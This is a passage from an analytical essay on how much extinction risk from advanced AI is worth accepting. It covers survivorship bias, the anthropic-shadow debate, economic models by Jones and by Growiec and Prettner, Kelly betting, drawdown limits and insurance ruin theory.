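Kalra's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) makes the best case for learning from use. A fleet of 100 cars would need more than 12 years to drive the required miles, but 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Kalra calls widespread deployment "the true test" and warns that overly strict standards might prevent it. Operating statistics show that some very complex products are extremely reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

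People have used AI on an enormous scale without catastrophe, and those who expected disaster should take that record seriously. If someone thought in late 2022 that chatbots on general release would bring a 50% chance of catastrophe each year, they should have put the chance of reaching late 2026 without one at 1 in 16. With a 1% annual risk, the chance would have been 96%. The record covers whatever people did with AI during those years, including writing, programming and an immense number of attempts at misuse.

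A large number of uses without catastrophe is less reassuring for a whole society than for one user. A billion messages a day for a year, with no catastrophe, would limit the risk to about 1 in 122 billion per message. That is negligible for a person about to send ten messages. But if the risk were at that limit, another year at the same volume would bring three catastrophes on average. A thousand times more messages in both years would give the same average, because the limit per message would be a thousand times lower. The limit on society's yearly risk therefore depends on how many years have passed without a catastrophe.

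Counting near misses can provide much more information than counting catastrophes. If one serious incident in ten ends in catastrophe, a catastrophe rate of 0.1 a year implies about one serious incident a year. At those rates, five years would pass without a catastrophe about 60% of the time, but without a serious incident only about 0.7% of the time. An absence of near misses would therefore be strong evidence of safety. But the actual record includes at least one, if we count the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and incident databases miss many cases.

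Deployment can be the true test for cars, but not for an event that nobody would survive, such as Taleb's example of a plane crash that could kill everyone.

### Markets that survived

A record can also look clean because it includes only survivors. Suppose 1,000 stock markets each have a 2% chance every year of closing for good and wiping out their investors, and otherwise rise by 2.04%. The average return is zero. After 50 years, about 364 markets are still open and have multiplied their investors' money by 2.75. A historian who studied only those would find steady gains and no disasters.

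Brown, Goetzmann and Ross described this effect in *Survival* (1995), showing that data restricted to surviving markets can make risky investments look rewarding even if they aren't. In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999), Jorion and Goetzmann collected share prices for 39 countries to see how unusual the American record was. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, faster than in any other country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. Over 75 years, prices grow about 24-fold at the American rate and less than double at the median rate.

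Unlike the loss in the peso problem, which hasn't happened yet, these losses did happen, in countries that the analyst left out. Some of America's lead may reflect real advantages, so 0.8% isn't necessarily the right forecast for American shares either. But an analyst who picks the American market because its record is long and unbroken has partly selected it for success.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) uses a medical example to show when survival is evidence. A researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and reports that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is worthless evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already reached 100. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, their survival would be excellent evidence.

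### The anthropic shadow

Only survivors can examine humanity's record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes us underestimate the risk of extinction. For example, an asteroid 100 kilometres across can't have hit Earth in the last million years, because we wouldn't be here if it had. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that observers can't see.

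Ćirković and colleagues' main example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving. Over a million years, half of all possible histories have no eruption and 5% have one that people survive, so only 0.05/0.55 = 1/11 of survivors find an eruption in that period of their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero, and they conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

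Thomas replies that the calculation leaves out the evidence from survival itself. A species is more likely to last if eruptions are rare, and this exactly cancels the bias. Let P be the chance of an eruption in each period and Q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The factor Q^k doesn't depend on P, so it can't favour one value of P over another. Someone estimating P should draw the same conclusion as they would from k heads in n coin tosses.

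Counting planets gives the same result. If P is 1/2 on 100,000 planets and 1/11 on another 100,000, with Q at 10% on all of them, about 139 planets in the first group and 39,100 in the second will still have life after 11 periods.

Among the survivors, 39% of violent planets but only 10% of quiet ones have had exactly one eruption. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect, in which a typical surviving violent planet shows one eruption in 11 periods. But there are only 139 surviving violent planets, compared with 39,100 quiet ones, so about 54 violent planets and 3,900 quiet ones have this record. An observer who finds one eruption in 11 periods is therefore almost 99% likely to live on a quiet planet. Thomas calls it base-rate neglect to ignore how few violent planets still have observers.

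Thomas argues that our survival can be evidence about the risk, even though we couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence, and we have the same facts about eruptions as the Martian, so we can too.

The objection also leads to bad decisions. Suppose a traveller has to cross a gorge and come back, and there are two bridges. One collapses under 90% of the people who cross it and the other under 10%, but the traveller doesn't know which is which. After surviving a crossing on a bridge picked at random, the traveller has an 82% chance of getting back alive on the same bridge and an 18% chance on the other. Someone who thought that surviving the first crossing was no evidence would see no reason to prefer the same bridge.

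In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor applies the two leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence to the Cold War. One theory treats us as random observers from whichever world exists, and the other gives more weight to worlds with more observers. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and we considered the two equally likely beforehand. Under both theories, our survival makes the 10% risk 90 times as likely as the 99% risk.

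Thomas has the stronger argument. Thomas concedes that some philosophers will dispute one step, about whether we should match our beliefs to known chances before or after taking account of who we are. But defenders of the anthropic shadow need a theory on which survival isn't evidence, and any such theory would imply that we should be indifferent between the two bridges.

Thomas's argument doesn't guarantee that survivors are right. If a historian survives ten rounds of Cowen's double-or-nothing game without knowing the odds, those ten wins favour a 99% chance of winning each round over a 51% chance by a factor of about 760. If the true chance were 51%, the historian would be wrong to favour 99%, but only about 1 game in 840 would last long enough for anyone to make that mistake.

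If Thomas is right, humanity's age is good evidence about natural dangers. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, so by the rule of three the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 67,000. For AI, the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence hardly matters, because advanced AI has existed for only a few years. Ignoring that evidence would give up only the factor of 1.6 that five years without catastrophe provide.

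## Can expected utility already account for an irreversible AI catastrophe?

A few years without a catastrophe can't show how large the risk from advanced AI is, but we can still ask how large a risk would be worth taking. Expected utility theory can answer this if we include extinction as an outcome with its own value and calculate over the whole future instead of one period, as we eventually did for the delivery robot. The loss from extinction then includes everything that would have come after it. Unlike the growth criterion, expected utility can assign that loss a finite value, so we can use it to distinguish large risks from small ones.

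### The largest risk worth taking

Suppose society has to decide once whether to build a powerful AI. If it doesn't, the future has a total value of U₀. If it does, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise the future has a higher value, U₁. With the value of extinction set at zero, building has the higher expected utility if (1 − δ) × U₁ is larger than U₀. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

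δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

If success would double the value of the future, society should accept a risk of up to 50%. If success would add 5%, the limit is 4.8%.

So we need to know how much better the future would be. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a year lived at consumption c the value

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where γ is risk aversion, as before, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + ln c. Jones chooses ū to fit the value that Americans put on their lives. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old, or about $250,000 for each remaining year, which is about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000.

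If today's consumption counts as 1, then with γ = 2 the formula is u = 7 − 1/c. A year at today's consumption is worth 6, a year at ten times that is worth 6.9, and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. No amount of wealth could therefore justify an extinction risk above 1 − 6/7, or 14%. With logarithmic utility, u = 6 + ln c, which has no ceiling. Someone with this utility function should accept a 49% chance of extinction, the odds in Cowen's game, if the prize were about 320 times today's consumption.

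Utility has a ceiling of this kind whenever γ is above 1, which is why a small change in γ can affect the answer so much.

Consumption would also grow without AI, which lowers the acceptable risk further. Jones assumes growth of 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and discounts the future at 2% a year, including a 1% death rate. With γ = 2, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table gives the limits for other assumptions.

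| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the highest acceptable extinction risk by only about two percentage points. At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

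Longer lives matter much more than wealth when γ is 2 or 3. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years add value even though the value of each year is capped. Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the limit. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the limit for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because longer lives add enough value to that future to outweigh a much higher risk of extinction.

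The 91% figure depends on birth rates staying the same, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. If a fixed number of people were born each year, doubling the length of their lives would justify a risk of up to 50%. Both results also depend on treating the death of one person in ten as exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people's instincts differ and that the limits could therefore be lower. Someone who wants humanity to continue for its own sake would not accept a large chance of ending it so that people could live longer if it survived.

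### When to stop

Jones also considers an AI that raises consumption by a rate g for each year that society uses it, with a hazard rate δ. In this version society chooses how long to run the AI. Another year is worth it as long as the growth is worth more than the lives at risk, so society should stop when

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. For the average American today, the left side is 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop when it reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33%. With γ = 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption rises 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4%.

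If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start. With logarithmic utility, doubling a 1% hazard rate changes the answer from 40 years to zero. Jones describes both rates as "completely made up".

If every dollar counted equally and only consumption had value, the left side would always be 1. Society would then run the AI forever as long as growth exceeded the hazard rate. Maximising expected value gave the same rule for the fast-growing civilisation with a 1% hazard rate. Expected utility avoids that conclusion because a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer.

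### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of utility function and reach a much lower limit. They compare 1.75% growth with 30% growth after an AI takes over the economy's main decisions, and discount the future at 3% a year. With γ = 1.5, their preferred value, they find that society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. Jones's model gives a limit of about 10% at the same γ, even though it assumes only 10% growth.

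Most of the gap comes from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for someone at subsistence, and don't adjust it to match what people pay for safety. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, against 6 in Jones's model. If the 47,000 is consumption in dollars, subsistence is one dollar a year. If subsistence were $1,000 a year, their formula would give a limit of about 9% instead of 0.28%.

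They also find that society should accept certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. This is nearly the same limit in another form, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after year 196 is worth only about 0.28% of the total.

In the model, the hazard rate for risks that build up gradually rises with consumption. If the rate levels off, society should accept the AI only if the rate stays below about 0.009% a year. If the rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should never build the AI at γ = 1.5.

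With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner estimate that society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in this scenario grows 30% a year, so about seven years of growth would make up for it. They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. Even if the strict limits depend on an odd choice of subsistence level, a model that doesn't use it supports this conclusion.

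### How much to spend on safety

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that companies will develop AI anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

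The model then accounts for how much safety spending can reduce the risk. Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He counts only people alive now. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

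Changing one assumption at a time gives 8.3% of GDP if the risk starts at 0.5%, and 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. If society also counts as many future people as are alive today, the figure rises to 29.5%.

The right amount to spend can also be zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is above 1: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

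Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk of catastrophe anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. But in each simulation society knows how large the risk is and how well spending works. A society that doesn't know has to choose one amount in advance, and the average across the simulations isn't necessarily the best choice. The simulations are still good evidence against spending almost nothing, since that is best mainly when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

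### Rare disasters in stock prices

Finance offers some evidence that expected utility can handle events too rare to appear in most samples. American shares have historically returned several percentage points a year more than safe government bills. According to the standard theory, this extra return should be about γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, times the variance of consumption growth. Consumption growth has a standard deviation of about 2% a year, so γ = 4 gives an extra return of only 0.16%.

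In 2006 the economist Robert Barro, developing an earlier idea of Thomas Rietz, argued that shareholders also earn compensation for rare disasters such as wars and depressions. He counted 60 falls of at least 15% in GDP per person in 35 countries during the twentieth century, which gives each country about a 1.7% chance of disaster a year. If a disaster cuts both consumption and the value of shares by a fraction b, and its yearly probability is p, it adds

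p × b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

to the extra return. With p = 1.7%, b = 40% and γ = 4, this is 4.6 percentage points, nearly 30 times what ordinary fluctuations contribute. A rare event can therefore dominate an expected-utility calculation without any change to the theory.

Barro could estimate p, the annual chance of disaster, because he had records from many countries. As with the peso, prices alone wouldn't have been enough, since γ = 3 and p = 3.1% would fit the same 4.6 points.

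### Several catastrophes at once

Economists usually judge each project on its own and recommend it if it is worth more than it costs. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that this rule can fail for catastrophes, because averting one changes the value of averting the others.

Suppose γ = 2 and society would give up 20% of its consumption forever to avert either one of two possible catastrophes, each of which would permanently reduce consumption. In Martin and Pindyck's model, it would then give up only 33.3% to avert both. If averting each one costs 19% of consumption, either project is worthwhile by itself. But paying 19% twice takes away 34.4%, so averting both is worse than averting neither. Paying for the first project leaves society with less to consume, so giving up more hurts more. It also makes the expected future richer, so further losses matter less.

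Extinction risks can interact in the opposite way. Suppose a civilisation gains the same benefit every year, discounts the future at 1% a year, and faces two separate dangers, such as AI and pandemics, each with a hazard rate of 1% a year. Its future is worth about 33 years of present benefit. Removing one danger raises this to 50 years, and removing the second raises it to 100. The second removal is worth three times as much as the first, because surviving AI is worth less if a pandemic may kill everyone afterwards.

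Jones suggests including other dangers by discounting the future more heavily, and expects them to make little difference if they are small. Setting a full budget for preventing catastrophe would require considering all the large dangers together and distinguishing those that make people poorer from those that could kill everyone.

### The dismal theorem

With fat tails, expected utility may give no usable answer. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) makes this argument about global warming.

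Let C be consumption in the distant future, with today's consumption set to 1. With γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption in that future is worth 1/C², which is four times as much as today if consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to 1% of today's level. The average of 1/C² over all possible futures is the expected marginal utility, which determines how much people should give up today to have a little more in the future.

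If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the expected marginal utility is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Averaging over its possible values turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same near the middle but has power-law tails that make the expected marginal utility infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem, and it holds for any finite amount of data.

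The infinity arises because marginal utility grows faster than the probability shrinks. Each time the logarithm of C falls by 1, marginal utility rises by a factor of e², or 7.4. The probability eventually falls much faster than that under a bell curve, but not under a power law. For example, suppose the probability density of the logarithm falls with the tenth power of its distance from zero. Worse futures contribute less and less to the average until consumption reaches about 0.7% of today's level. Below that point, they contribute more and more, without limit.

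### What happens when marginal utility has a limit

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. One condition is that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. For an average American, 0.7% of today's consumption is about $270 a year. Nobody could live on much less, so the theorem's infinite result comes from consumption levels at which everybody would already be dead.

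In a 2011 symposium, Pindyck objected on similar grounds that once marginal utility has a limit, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that consumption halves. With γ = 2, the expected marginal utility is 1.3. Now suppose the risk is instead a 1% chance that consumption halves and a 0.01% chance that it collapses to the minimum needed to survive. If that minimum is 1% of today's consumption, the expected marginal utility is about 2.0, and the rare collapse matters more than the 10% chance of halving. If the minimum is 10% of today's consumption, the expected marginal utility is only about 1.04, and the collapse matters less.

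Weitzman had expected this objection and put a floor under consumption. He related the floor to how much society would pay to lower the chance of its destruction. If society values its survival at 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it values survival at 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. A 1% chance of hitting the floor adds about 100 to expected marginal utility with the higher floor and about 10,000 with the lower one. The result is finite but depends on what Weitzman called "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand". In his symposium article, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities.

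Nordhaus and Pindyck have the better argument about the infinity. If the future has a finite value, the expected loss from extinction is also finite, because nothing can be worse than losing all of that value. The expected loss is the probability of extinction multiplied by the value of the future. But that value is very uncertain, and Weitzman has the better argument about the sensitivity. The choice between valuing a year of life at 6 years of consumption and at 430 accounts for most of the difference between a limit of 10% and one of 0.28%.

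With γ = 2, Jones's formula also assigns a negative value to a year of life for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, one-seventh of the American average. Billions of people live on less and want to go on living. A formula fitted to average Americans is therefore a doubtful guide to a gamble that everyone on Earth would have to take.

### Two numbers that nobody has measured

These models account for irreversibility, because extinction permanently ends the sum of future value. The dispute about ergodicity hardly affects them, since they already evaluate each possible history from beginning to end. Their results depend mainly on the probability of catastrophe and on γ.

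The available probabilities are opinions. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner list published guesses from below 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95%, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the existential risk is 10% and successful AI brings 10% growth but does not lengthen lives, Jones's model recommends building the AI when γ is 1 but not when γ is 2, with the switch at about 1.5.

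Economists have estimated γ from how people save, work and invest. Growiec and Prettner consider values from 0.7 to 2, which they say comfortably cover the reasonable estimates, and the answer changes well inside that range. The estimates come from individuals facing ordinary risks, and Growiec and Prettner point out that it isn't obvious how these relate to humanity's caution about extinction. The usual formula also uses γ to measure both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time, though someone could easily dislike one strongly and not the other.

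People who agree on γ can still reasonably disagree about the gamble if their consumption differs. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's formula gives a limit of 4.9% for someone with average American consumption. The limit is 10% for someone who consumes half as much and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice as much. In practice, a few political leaders or company heads may make the decision, and Growiec and Prettner suggest that such people seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

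The definition of success also matters. In Jones's models, value depends only on consumption and survival, so permanent disempowerment counts as a success if people live long, comfortable lives. Growiec and Prettner group it with extinction. Neither seems right for every case, since a comfortable life without power is probably better than extinction but worse than the same life with power. Jones's models also leave out the option to wait, although he notes that delaying until safety research has lowered the risk might be best.

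## Which decision criteria from finance limit the chance of ruin?

Banks, insurers and professional gamblers also face ruin, and they usually limit the chance of it, or the size of a bad loss, and then earn as much as they can within that limit. Few of them start by choosing a value of γ. Several of these rules still require putting a value on extinction, though they appear to avoid it.

To compare the rules, suppose a society must choose one of three policies and keep to it for 50 years. Each year, the fast policy brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of ruin, the slow policy brings 4% growth and a 0.1% chance of ruin, and the stop policy brings 1% growth and no risk of ruin. If the society survives, it ends up 117 times as rich under fast, 7.1 times under slow and 1.6 times under stop. Its chance of surviving all 50 years is 61% under fast, 95.1% under slow and 100% under stop.

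| Rule | Fast | Slow | Stop | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value after 50 years (multiple of the start) | 71 | 6.8 | 1.6 | Fast |
| Highest long-run growth rate | minus infinity | minus infinity | 1% a year | Stop |
| Lowest chance of ruin in 50 years | 39% | 4.9% | 0 | Stop |
| Highest growth with at least a 95% chance of surviving 50 years | ruled out | 4% a year | 1% a year | Slow |
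| Lowest one-year value at risk, at 97.5% | 10% gain | 4% gain | 1% gain | Fast |
| Lowest one-year expected shortfall, at 97.5% | 34% loss | 0.16% loss | 1% gain | Stop |

### Kelly's gambler

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) introduced the growth criterion in the second row through the example of a gambler who learns baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at even money. If the results he receives are always correct, he should bet everything each time. If they are correct 60% of the time, betting everything still gives the highest expected value, but his chance of getting through ten bets without going broke is only 0.6%.

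Kelly's gambler instead bets a fixed fraction f of current capital each time. If the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, capital grows over the long run at the rate

q ln(1 + f) + p ln(1 − f)

which is highest at f = q − p. With a wire that is right 60% of the time, the gambler should bet 20%, and the capital doubles about every 34 bets.

Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives a more general formula. Thorp, a mathematician who worked out how to beat casinos at blackjack, considers a bet that gains b per dollar staked or loses a, with an average gain of m. The best fraction is

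f = m/(a × b)

For the coin toss, m is 0.05, a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, which gives the 25% stake found earlier. Growth falls to zero at a stake of 50%, as before.

Kelly wrote that his argument applies only if the gambler can reinvest profits and vary the amount at stake. If the gambler's wife allows a stake of one dollar a week and no reinvestment, the gambler should maximise expected value instead. Kelly also noted that if the game stops after a known number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune, which is close to Samuelson's later objection.

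### Betting too much

The formula can ruin a player who overestimates their odds. Suppose a player believes that heads has a 56% chance when the coin is fair. The formula then gives a stake of 52%, and the player eventually goes broke even though the bet is favourable. A player who instead believes the chance is 44% sees no advantage and keeps their money.

The average return is the number that matters most and one of the hardest to estimate. Ziemba and MacLean report in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that errors in average returns typically do about 20 times as much damage to a portfolio as errors in covariances (how returns move together), and about ten times as much as errors in variances. For someone who maximises growth, the damage from errors in average returns, variances and covariances is in a ratio of about 100 to 3 to 1.

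The usual remedy is fractional Kelly, which means betting only a fixed share of the Kelly stake. In the coin toss, a player who bets 12.5% instead of 25% keeps three-quarters of the growth. The chance that their wealth ever falls to half its starting level drops from about 47% to about 12%. *Optimal Betting* (2025) gives a statistical reason for betting this way, describing research in which a fractional stake based on the true odds amounts to a full stake based on estimates pulled back towards a neutral value.

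Ziemba and MacLean show the danger of overbetting with 3,000 simulated 40-year histories in which an investor divides their wealth between American shares and safe government bills. The Kelly stake is 153% of wealth in shares, which requires borrowing. An investor with about half that stake ended their worst history with 70% of their starting wealth, while one with slightly more than the full stake ended theirs with a debt of 133 times their starting wealth. The most aggressive investor, at 1.57 times the Kelly stake, had by far the highest average final wealth, about 900 times the starting amount. But only 1,375 of that investor's histories ended with a tenfold gain, compared with 2,276 for the half-Kelly investor.

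Options, which are contracts whose payouts depend on the price of another asset, can also protect against estimation errors. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) proves, for a simple market model, that adding an option allows a strategy whose long-run growth is robust to such errors. This hedge works only if the option's seller is still there to pay.

The Kelly stake can be very large even when total loss is possible. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of Pabrai's wealth, but he put in 10%.

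The fast policy repeats the same 1% chance of total loss every year. An investor who could split their wealth between fast and stop, and restore the split every year, would maximise growth by putting 88% in fast. Their wealth would grow by about 6.6% a year on average, because the 12% in stop would survive each disaster and could be used to rebuild. A society on one planet has nothing beyond the disaster's reach, so if it chooses fast, its stake is always 100% and its growth rate is minus infinity. Kelly's second requirement is not met, and the best share in fast falls from 88% to zero.

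### Limits on drawdown

Many investors want to avoid heavy losses on the way as well as to grow in the long run. A drawdown, as Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, define it, is the largest fall in wealth below its starting level. Their method maximises growth while keeping the probability that wealth ever falls below a fraction α of the start under a limit β. If r is the factor by which each bet multiplies wealth, the stake must satisfy

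E[r^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = ln β/ln α

Here E is the expected value. Suppose the investor wants less than a 10% chance of ever losing more than 30%, so α is 0.7, β is 0.1 and λ is 6.46. Wealth raised to the power −λ starts at 1 and is never negative, and the condition prevents it from growing on average. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, which is its value when wealth has fallen by 30%.

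In the coin toss, this condition limits the stake to 6.7%, about a quarter of the Kelly stake. Growth falls by just over half, from 0.62% to 0.29% a toss. The condition also keeps the chance of losing half below 1.1%. With the full Kelly stake, the chance of losing more than 30% at some point would be about two in three.

Busseti and colleagues note that fractional Kelly is an ad hoc way to limit drawdowns, and in their simulations their own method produced faster growth for the same risk. But both approaches rely on the investor always keeping some cash. Under both the fast and slow policies, r can be zero, which makes r^(−λ) infinite for any positive λ. The condition therefore excludes both policies, even for someone willing to accept a 99% chance of a 99% loss. This happens because the condition limits risk over all future time, and any constant hazard rate eventually leads to ruin.

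*Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) models a player who must stop on reaching a wealth floor and leaves with a fixed residual value. The player has a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet, so the ordinary Kelly stake is 10% of wealth. Over a very long game, a player who starts with about 2.7 times the floor should bet only 6.8%, and one who starts with 7.4 times the floor should bet 8.3%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best stake is always below Kelly's if wealth moves continuously and can reach the floor before the game ends. An observer who didn't know about the floor would think the poorer player was more afraid of risk.

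If wealth moves in jumps, the best stake close to the floor can instead be above Kelly's. Suppose a player has 105, the floor is 100, and a player who is stopped leaves with 90. Losing a 22% stake would take the player down to about 82, but the rules leave them with 90, so somebody else absorbs the difference. Zhang and colleagues compare this to limited liability but warn against taking the analogy too far, because their model has no creditors. Still, a similar incentive to take larger risks could exist for any organisation that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm it caused.

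All of this requires a residual value above zero, so for extinction the approach needs the same arbitrary remainder as the growth criterion did.

### Safety first

The economist Arthur Roy proposed in 1952 that investors should above all avoid disaster. Under Roy's safety-first rule, an investor names a disastrous return d and chooses the portfolio with the lowest probability of falling below it. Roy didn't assume that the investor knew the whole distribution. If a portfolio has an average return μ and standard deviation σ, a general inequality by the mathematician Chebyshev guarantees that

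P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ²/(μ − d)²

so the investor can choose the portfolio with the largest (μ − d)/σ.

Suppose disaster means losing 20%. One portfolio returns 7% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 25%. The probability of disaster is at most 14% for the first portfolio and 61% for the second, so Roy's investor chooses the first. If returns follow a bell curve, the probabilities are only about 0.3% and 10%. These upper bounds hold for any distribution with a finite variance, so they don't apply to losses with a tail exponent of 2 or below.

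Under Roy's rule, the best of the three policies is stop, because it is the only one with zero chance of ruin. Stop would still be best if the chance of ruin under fast were one in a billion. In 1955 the economist Lester Telser suggested a more flexible version, in which the investor fixes an acceptable probability of disaster and then maximises the average return within that limit. A 95% survival floor is a rule of this kind, and under it the best policy is slow.

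Slow also makes better use of the permitted risk. If the society could switch policies, it could use up nearly the whole 5% with five years of fast and then stop for 45 years, but it would end up 2.5 times as rich, against 7.1 times under slow. This is because, compared with stop, slow adds more than three times as much growth per unit of hazard as fast does.

The survival floor treats every policy above it as equally safe, so a policy with 3.9% growth and no risk would rank below the slow policy, which grows slightly faster. A policy with a 94.9% chance of survival is rejected, whatever its benefits. These cut-offs are artificial, and the result also depends on the horizon. The slow policy meets a 95% floor for 51 years but not for 52, and its chance of survival over a century is 90%.

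A floor can also allow more risk as time passes. Suppose the society follows slow for 45 years, survives, and then applies the same 95% floor to the remaining five years. Fast now meets the floor, since its five-year survival chance is 95.1%. But at the start, the chance of surviving 45 years of slow and then five of fast was only 91%. If the society applied the floor to one year at a time, it could choose fast every year, and its chance of surviving 50 years would be 61%.

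Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, study this problem for machines that learn indefinitely. They call a measure static if it assesses risk at one fixed date, and time-consistent if the ranking of two outcomes can't reverse as the date approaches. They argue that a static measure can't guide an agent with no end date. If the date is fixed, the assessment ignores everything after it, and if the date is postponed forever, the agent needs unlimited memory. A society could meet a 50-year survival floor and still arrive at year 51 with an even chance of extinction, because the floor ignores what happens after year 50.

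### How much capital keeps an insurer solvent

Insurers ask a related question about how much capital they need to keep the chance of ruin low. The standard model goes back to the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg in 1903. An insurer starts with capital u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random at an average rate λ (unrelated to the λ in the drawdown formula) and have an average size μ. Ruin means that capital ever falls below zero. It is certain unless premiums exceed average claims, meaning c > λμ.

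How fast the chance of ruin falls as capital rises depends on the tail of the claims. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) sets out the two classical results. If claims have a thin tail, the chance of ruin for large u is approximately

k × e^(−Ru)

where k and R are constants that depend on the premiums and claims. If claims have a fat tail, it is approximately

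λ/(c − λμ) × (the integral from u upwards of the probability that a claim exceeds z, over z)

For a power law with tail exponent α, this falls only as u^(−(α−1)).

Suppose the average claim is 1, one claim arrives per year on average, and premiums are 1.2 a year. The table shows how much capital the insurer needs if claims follow a thin-tailed exponential distribution or a power law with an exponent of 2.

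| Acceptable chance of ever being ruined | Capital needed, thin tail | Capital needed, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 54 | about 50,000 |
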